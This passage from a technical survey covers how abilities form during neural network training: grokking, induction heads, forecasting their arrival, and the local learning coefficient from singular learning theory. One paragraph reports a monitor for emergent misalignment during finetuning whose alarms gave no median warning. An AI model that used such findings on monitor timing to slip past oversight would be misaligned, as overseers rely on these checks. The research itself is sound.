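The explanations differ on whether the parameter norm has to fall for grokking to occur. Kumar and colleagues show by counterexample that it doesn't always have to, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between norm and delay is still unclear. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent can favour efficient circuits even without weight decay.

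In other respects, the explanations complement each other. Varma and colleagues don't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn, and a lazy start is a plausible reason. But lazy training doesn't explain ungrokking, in which a network that already has good features loses its ability to generalise. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards the rich one while still fitting the data. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift.

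Even a combined account of this kind may not cover every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. It is therefore more likely that several mechanisms can produce the delay than that a single one explains every case.

### Grokking in language models

A language model sees most of its pretraining data only once, so it has little opportunity to fit the data long before it generalises. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training and test loss are then the same. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between the two losses disappeared, but both still fell sharply after some time. A language model could therefore suddenly learn an algorithm without grokking.

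A large model also learns many things at once, and Varma and colleagues expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Modular addition has just two groups of circuits, and the more efficient group is learned more slowly. Without such a clear division, there is less reason to expect a sharp transition.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses a broader definition of grokking. It examines ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model, and compares how well the model has memorised samples of its pretraining text with its results on benchmarks in mathematics, code and other areas. But answering benchmark questions is a different task from predicting the next token. Benchmark scores could lag behind memorisation because the questions require several skills, or because partly correct answers earn no credit.

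A closer parallel to the original experiment would compare a model's performance on text it has seen many times with its performance on unseen text of the same kind. Researchers would also need to show that a general circuit was growing while the model still relied on memorisation. Fine-tuning is a more promising place to look than pretraining because it often makes several passes over a small dataset.

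## How attention circuits form and whether their arrival can be forecast

Language models have little opportunity to grok, but at least one circuit forms in them abruptly, early in training. Its main part is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers know how this circuit works and which of its parts usually forms first, so it is a good test of whether they can forecast a transition.

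### The induction circuit

Suppose a model's input is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C followed B earlier, so C is a reasonable prediction for the next token. The circuit that makes this prediction needs two attention heads in different layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | A | B | C | A |
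| Attention of the induction head from position 5 | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the third position encodes "C, which came after B". In the later layer, the induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. The current token is B, so the head attends to the third position and copies C, which raises the logit of C.

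A single ordinary layer can't do this. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each of them. In the first layer, the key at the third position contains information about C but not about the B before it.

The circuit works for any tokens, even random ones, but it sometimes makes the model's predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, in which "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

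### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing the parameters. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Subtracting removes much of the general improvement that affects both tokens.

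In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window, roughly from 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (about 1 to 3 billion in the small models). It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th.

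In the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The coincidence is striking, but the heads and the ability could have a common cause. For example, the models may have learned at this point how to combine layers, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. The largest models also had only about 15 checkpoints each, so changes that look simultaneous could have happened at different points in training.

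### Changing when the circuit can form

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could contain the whole circuit. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here k_j is the original key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. When σ(α) is 0.5, the key at the third position in A B C A B is half C's key and half B's. A head in the first layer can then find the position after the earlier B without a previous-token head.

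One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning abruptly, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models went through the transition earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from finished models. In small models without perceptrons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, which the researchers consider their strongest evidence. This shows that the finished model relies on these heads but, as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the ability developed because the heads formed. A model could acquire an ability some other way and come to depend on a particular head later. The smeared-key experiment addresses this possibility because changing when the circuit can form also changes when the ability appears.

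The experiment is not conclusive, because smeared keys might help other circuits too, and Olsson and colleagues trained such models with only one or two layers. The results suggest that induction heads are enough for a large improvement in small models, but they don't show that these heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. In-context learning also includes learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that other heads, some of which start out as induction heads, come to contribute most to that ability.

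### Smooth parts and a sharp drop

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined why the transition is so abrupt. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on a small task. Each sequence shows two labeled handwritten characters and then repeats one of them, and the network has to give its label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to read them from the context. Its loss stays flat while it guesses between the two labels, then drops almost to zero.

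Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. The strongest one achieved about 98% accuracy on its own, and the others together did too when it was removed. Removing one head at a time can therefore make an important head look unnecessary.

To study how the circuit forms, the researchers held some of its steps at their correct values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They identified three interacting parts: passing on information about the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly when the network had to learn only the copying, and nearly as smoothly when it had to learn only the matching. When it had to learn several parts together, the plateau and the sudden drop returned.

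The reason is the same as for the product of two weights near a saddle point. Suppose the three parts have strengths a, b and c, the output is abc, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

so each part learns slowly while the others are weak. If all three start at 0.1, the output takes 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, and only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If b and c are 1 from the start, a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, with no plateau.

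The data also affect when each part is learned. More kinds of character slowed the learning of the matching but not the copying, while more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. The sudden drop needs no special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads came from all parts of training, not mainly from the window in which the heads appeared.

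The heads that make up a circuit can change after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked every head in three models of roughly 1 billion parameters. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the time the circuit formed put 165 and 156 times as much attention on the right position as a head that spread its attention evenly would. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1, so a study of only the finished model would miss both heads.

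### How in-context learning can fade

In-context learning can disappear. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a similar task in which every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either read the label from the context or memorise it in its parameters. To test whether the network was using the context, they gave the characters new labels that appeared only in the context.

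Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so its results showed no decline. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more kinds of character slowed it, and penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it. In a sense this is the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a general solution to one that relies on memory.

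In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer network stay much the same, but heads in the first layer switch from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The network then uses its memory of which label belongs to the character, but that label must still appear in the context for the network to copy it.

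Because the two strategies share the second layer, the slower one helps the faster one to appear before eventually replacing it. The researchers used this finding to make the ability last by including in the context exactly the same image as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character. With this change, the network no longer came to prefer the memory-based strategy.

These are small networks on artificial tasks, but induction can also weaken in a language model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports that the highest induction score of any head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. A score of 1 means that the head puts all its attention on the right token.

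### Circuits for grammar and facts

Other attention circuits also form before the abilities they support. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, and the model's grammatical judgements improved soon after.

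Chen and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models preferred the grammatical sentence in 67% of test pairs, compared with 74% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. They never showed the usual sudden improvement. The researchers intervened during training because a head in a finished model might be left over from an earlier stage. Removing such a head could do damage because it has become entangled with other components, even if the model doesn't need it for grammar.

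Rewarding grammatical attention throughout training left the grammar score at 74% but raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss, although this advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical attention heads compete with another useful strategy early in training.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented biographies. The models quickly learned which birthplaces were common, but their loss then plateaued before they learned who was born where. A model has to attend to a person's name to recall their birthplace. Until it does, training to correct its birthplace errors mostly changes how it processes irrelevant words.

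The researchers tested this explanation by training new models with attention patterns from an existing one. Patterns from after the plateau made the plateau disappear. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, because early attention goes to words that indicate the type of fact instead of the name.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, and the plateau was shorter if some people appeared more often than others. Training on the repeated biographies of a few people can thus form the attention circuit that the model later uses to learn about everyone else. Someone who compared the model just before and after it learned a rarely mentioned person's birthplace would miss the contribution of this earlier training.

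### Predicting formation from the training settings

A researcher can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

U is the number of steps before the heads begin to form, B is the number of texts in a batch, and C is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, but the model processes 55% more tokens before the heads begin to form. Model size made no significant difference.

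Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, but tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and even rough predictions correlate well over such a range. For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Howe found almost no induction in these models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next checkpoint he examined, at about 2.1 billion, so the heads formed at least 30% later than predicted.

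Whether the heads form at all depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often a reappearing token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, heads formed if the following token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. When it matched 10% of the time, no heads formed, however often tokens reappeared.

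Longer texts can make the transition happen earlier or later. It came earlier with longer texts in the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, partly because longer texts contain more repetition. But Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head formed in a minimal task grew with the square of the context length. Longer contexts also make the right token harder to find, and this can outweigh the benefit of repetition when the task is simple retrieval.

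### Forecasting individual runs

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe studied whether the previous-token head could predict the remaining differences between runs. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. He counted a run as having acquired induction once it predicted repeated random sequences much better the second time. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

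The forecasting rule raises an alarm when the previous-token score of any first-layer head reaches 0.10. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training steps taken to acquire it.

A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a transition that was already under way. A high correlation therefore does not by itself show that a signal gives useful warning.

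Howe used half the runs to derive a rule that forecasts induction 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct for all 15 remaining runs. He then tested it on new runs without changing the rule, and it was correct for 10 of 10 with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The forecast beats a constant guess, but only by a modest number of steps, since guessing step 6,525 would have been within 900 steps for all 30 original runs.

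The delay between the alarm and induction depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction. Howe therefore forecast that induction would occur at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, which was correct for all five runs with a new learning rate.

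For an alarm at step 5,500, the proportional rule gives a range of about 6,100 to 7,480, while the original rule gives 6,325 to 6,625. The proportional rule works better in new settings, but its range is nearly as wide as the spread among the original runs.

### False alarms and changed conditions

A forecasting rule also has to avoid predicting an ability that won't develop. Howe trained "blocked" runs in which induction could not develop because the data contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. The simple rule gave no false alarms on these runs.

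He then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. This gave previous-token heads a different reason to form, and the rule gave false alarms on all 10 blocked runs. Requiring the previous-token signal and early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. In the 10 runs that did acquire induction, the combined rule ranked the onset times in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It gave no false alarms on any of the study's 33 blocked runs, although this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

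Howe developed these tests on 466 grokking runs, where several promising signals had failed. Under familiar conditions, a forecaster that combined several measurements, including the weight norm, gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. Its warning time fell to zero when he changed training so that the norm no longer tracked generalisation. A direct measure of what the network had learned still worked, but was more prone to false alarms. Combining that measure with limits on the norm taken from earlier experiments gave 12,400 steps of warning.

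Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work for handwritten digits, nor did thresholds fitted to digits work for arithmetic. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms below 5%, because networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before their transition. Another signal, which initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, failed on new runs. It had mostly detected Howe's modifications to the runs rather than approaching generalisation.

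### From induction to unknown abilities

Publicly released language models also provide evidence. Howe found that the previous-token head formed before induction in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. After 1 billion tokens, for example, OLMo 2 had a previous-token head but could not yet do induction. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) fitted a forecasting rule to five Pythia models and applied it to six other public models. The median error was about 5%, compared with 42.5% for predictions from randomly chosen heads. The models in Dong's study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and all had finished training before the test.

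These results show that researchers can forecast induction in small models from a part of the circuit that forms earlier. This requires knowing which part forms early, and nobody knows that for most abilities. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence of internal warning signs comes from examining a model's checkpoints after training has finished. Examples include the progress measures for grokking and transitions detected with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity.

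Howe also had many similar runs for calibration and blocked runs for measuring false alarms. A developer of a very large model may have only one full-scale run, and can't assume that a rule fitted to small models will still work. Smaller blocked runs could help, but only if the developer already knows which ability to block.

Researchers can forecast an ability across model sizes without knowing the circuit behind it. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who fine-tune small models on a task so that the ability appears in weaker models than usual. They use the way this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability without fine-tuning. The researcher still has to choose the task in advance.

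Internal or behavioural signals of a known danger may also come too late. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor that estimates how misaligned a model has become and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 6%. In 24 runs, both the estimate and the measured rate of misalignment crossed that level. The alarm came before the measured rate crossed it in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4, so the median lead was zero steps.

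## Loss-landscape degeneracy and stages of learning

To forecast induction, researchers had to know which circuit to look for. They can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of effective complexity, without knowing this, because it depends only on how the loss changes near a checkpoint's parameters. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

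### Why standard statistics fails

The network with two weights in a row is such a model. Its output is ab times its input, so a = 1, b = 1 gives the same outputs as a = 2, b = 0.5. If the right product is 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect solution. At a = b = 1, the Hessian of the loss ½(1 − ab)² is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve, in which one weight rises while the other falls.

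A solution is degenerate if the parameters can move away from it in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, so that its incoming weights can take any value. Textbook statistics assumes a single best setting, around which the loss curves upwards in every direction. The remaining uncertainty about the parameters after n examples is then the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), divided by n. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse, so the formula cannot be used. Large networks have many such directions.

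### Complexity as volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in simple cases. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly equally good settings are plentiful. The table shows four losses with two parameters, a and b, that each range from −1 to 1.

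| Loss | Shape | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Bowl | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a² | Valley with a level floor | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | Valley with a flatter cross-section | 1.26 | 0.40 | 1/4 |
| a²b² | Two crossing valleys | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

In the first three rows, each direction adds ½ to the LLC if the loss rises quadratically along it, ¼ if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is flat. A quadratic bowl with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2. In the last row, the area shrinks less than tenfold because the multiplicity is 2.

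Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. Multiplying the bowl's loss by 100 makes its sharpness 100 times as large and divides both areas by 100, but the LLC is still 1.

### Free energy and Bayesian phase transitions

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss.

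To find the posterior probability of a whole region, one has to add up these terms. Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little, and the rest occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the minimum loss. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this total, so a region with lower free energy is more probable:

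$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Watanabe proved that these are the leading terms for large n. The first measures how badly the region fits the data, and the second penalises complexity. Because the first grows faster with n, more data can make a complex solution more probable than a simpler one.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 2, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 10. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 8 ln n, which gives n ≈ 7,090.

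| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | Simple |
| 6,000 | 617.4 | 627.0 | Simple, by about 15,000 to 1 |
| 7,090 | 726.7 | 726.8 | About equal |
| 8,000 | 818.0 | 809.9 | Complex, by about 3,300 to 1 |

This reversal is a Bayesian phase transition whose control parameter is the number of examples. Neither solution changes as the probability moves from one to the other. Levine adds that λ also governs generalisation in the Bayesian setting, where the expected excess error on new data is about λ/n.

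### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead take random samples of parameter settings around a checkpoint w\* and measure how much worse they are on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

The sampler adds to gradient descent random noise, which moves the parameters away from the checkpoint, and a weak pull of strength γ back toward it. The setting β, usually 1/ln n, controls how much weight the loss gradient has relative to the noise.

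A bowl-shaped loss shows why this works. If the loss along one direction is kw² and the pull is negligible, the samples form a bell curve with an average loss of 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the correct value of ½, whatever k is. But if the pull is as strong as the restraint from the loss, the same direction contributes only ¼, so the estimate depends on the sampler's settings.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true LLC is known from theory. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on such networks and found that those with adaptive step sizes were the most accurate. No one knows the true LLC of a transformer, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known values, it is hard to judge whether a sampler has converged.

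### Two kinds of transition in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the theory with actual training. Its network is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct the original six. Each input corresponds to a vector in the plane, and in many of the solutions where the gradient is zero, these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon.

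A pentagon, which leaves one input out, has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLCs differ by 1.5 because the hexagon constrains three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. The free energy formula predicts that the hexagon becomes more probable than the pentagon at about 600 examples. In samples from the posterior, the change occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

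Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a dynamical transition, in which a single network leaves one plateau and settles at another as the number of training steps increases and the number of examples stays fixed. In their training runs, the plateaus also matched the polygon solutions, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop in the loss. They suggest that a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions underlies every dynamical transition. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

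The reverse doesn't hold. No network was seen moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 training examples, enough to make the hexagon more probable. Training changes a network in small steps, so it may not reach a distant solution even when that solution has the higher posterior probability. Free energy alone therefore doesn't predict which transitions will happen in training.

### Stages in small transformers

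Developmental interpretability applies these ideas to larger networks. Barez and colleagues describe its aim as understanding the process that produces a model's abilities, including which stages come before a given mechanism. The research organisation Timaeus does much of the work. Simon and colleagues see this research programme as pursuing the same goal as their own proposed theory of learning, but with different tools.

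In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to predict the next output of a linear rule from earlier pairs of inputs and outputs. The researchers placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, and looked for changes in the model within each stage.

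| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and uses their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
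| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs as some weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse of weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

The boundaries of the language model's first four stages appeared in all five runs, each with a different random seed. Late estimates were noisier, and in three of the runs LM5 split further. The boundaries also depend on how much smoothing the researchers apply and how flat a stretch must be to count as a boundary. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four boundaries.

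Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this method can detect a change even when researchers don't know the finished mechanism. But it is less sensitive to the start of a change. For example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs, and there is no separate stage boundary at that point.

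The LLC also fell in some stages, including LM3, LR3 and LR4. The usual free energy account, like saddle-to-saddle dynamics, describes solutions of growing complexity. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing. In the regression model, the collapsed weights may account for part of the fall, since many parameters stop affecting the output. Although the paper's title uses the word "drives", Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

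### The coefficient of a single head

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced two variants. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the whole training distribution. Researchers can also combine the two.

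In the same kind of two-layer language model, heads with similar jobs had similar weight-refined curves over training. An automatic grouping of the curves matched a classification based on what the heads do. Heads in the second layer that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with low values, and heads that had memorised many multigrams ended with high ones. (A multigram is a common set of tokens in a fixed order, sometimes with gaps.)

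Two induction heads had almost the same final value on ordinary training data, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn. The predictions that suffered most without the higher-scoring head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This shows that the head matters more for code, but it doesn't show that code in the training data formed the head. Bayesian influence functions, which use similar sampling, estimate the influence of individual examples.

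The refined LLCs also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. They used text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only simple multigrams, to measure how much information each head held about such patterns. From about stage LM3, this measure fell relative to the ordinary LLC, and it fell unexpectedly far for multigram heads in the first layer. They suspected that these heads were shifting from simple patterns to supplying information to the second layer.

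They tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets. Late in training, replacing the information it received from the first-layer multigram heads with averages raised the loss on nested brackets, but by the end the replacement had little effect on brackets without nesting. The change came at about the time the LLC curves had suggested. The intervention is the main evidence for the circuit, but the researchers used the LLC to work out where and when to look.

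### Larger models and doubts about the estimates

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This comparison is a useful check on LLC estimates when the true value is unknown. But quantisation shifts the weights slightly, so the result mainly confirms that the estimate reflects tolerance to such shifts.

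A harder test is whether the LLC identifies the parts of a model that perform a known computation. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets. Without using the LLC, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and perceptrons as the circuit for this task. Removing the information about open brackets from the relevant components cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same amount of random information had little effect.

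Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling settings nearly as good as the trained weights. When they pulled the samples back toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. They therefore restricted the samples to a small region in which the predictions stayed almost the same.

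Inside that region the loss was nearly quadratic, and higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. The estimate was in effect a count of the directions with curvature above a threshold. This count differs from sharpness, which depends on a single direction, but researchers can compute it from the eigenvalues of a curvature matrix without singular learning theory. There was also no natural place to set the threshold, because the curvatures showed no gap between constrained and free directions.

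At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage caused by removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in the LLC estimate followed changes in importance for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, which a count of constrained directions doesn't measure. The LLC could therefore miss the strengthening of a circuit that has already formed. These results cover one model and one artificial task.

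Other work aims to improve the measurements. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) addresses errors from noisy loss evaluations, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume estimate that needs fewer samples and no artificial pull. Timaeus and its collaborators have also developed susceptibilities, a related measure that connects data with internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses them to reduce bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers during post-training.

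### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

The main objection to using singular learning theory to explain training has three premises:

1. The theory's theorems concern Bayesian posteriors as the number of examples grows.
2. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space and may never reach the most probable region.
3. Researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events afterwards, so some of the matches could be chance.

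If all three are true, a change in the LLC may accompany a new stage of learning without explaining it.

Proponents accept that the theorems are Bayesian but argue that gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling for the theory to be useful. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable settings, training settles into a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which regions the network can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that noise can pull gradient descent towards more degenerate solutions. The result doesn't cover weight decay or activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU.

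These results make it more plausible that networks end up in degenerate regions. They provide less evidence about earlier stages, when the loss is still falling. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, and cites experiments in which this was informative. That justifies using the LLC to describe a checkpoint, but not using free energy to predict where training will go next.

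The multigram circuit is the best answer to the objection that researchers match changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) to training events only after the fact, because in that case they used the LLC curves to form a hypothesis and then tested it. Intervening on the LLC itself would give stronger evidence. *Patterning* (2026) begins to do this by using the LLC as a target when shaping what a network learns.

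The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum, but researchers estimate it throughout training, including on the plateaus in saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which lie near saddle points. The loss can still fall from a saddle point, so the volume of settings that are at least nearly as good doesn't shrink to zero. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates away from minima by using a strong enough pull, but they have no theory of what those estimates measure. Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where the path of training is known. The open problem is to define a suitable measure at each saddle and then prove or refute that it rises every time the loss drops.

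## How representations form while a language model is trained

A change in the local learning coefficient can show that a network has reorganised, but not what it now represents. To find that out, researchers look for features at each checkpoint, but a feature found at one checkpoint is not automatically matched to one at the next.

A feature's direction can change during training while its meaning stays the same. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. At step 1,000 the first number is high for French text, and by step 10,000 the second is high instead. The French feature's direction has turned from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a researcher who kept reading only the first number would think the feature had vanished. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found that many feature directions in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model kept drifting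 after the features' meanings had stabilized.

### Matching features across checkpoints

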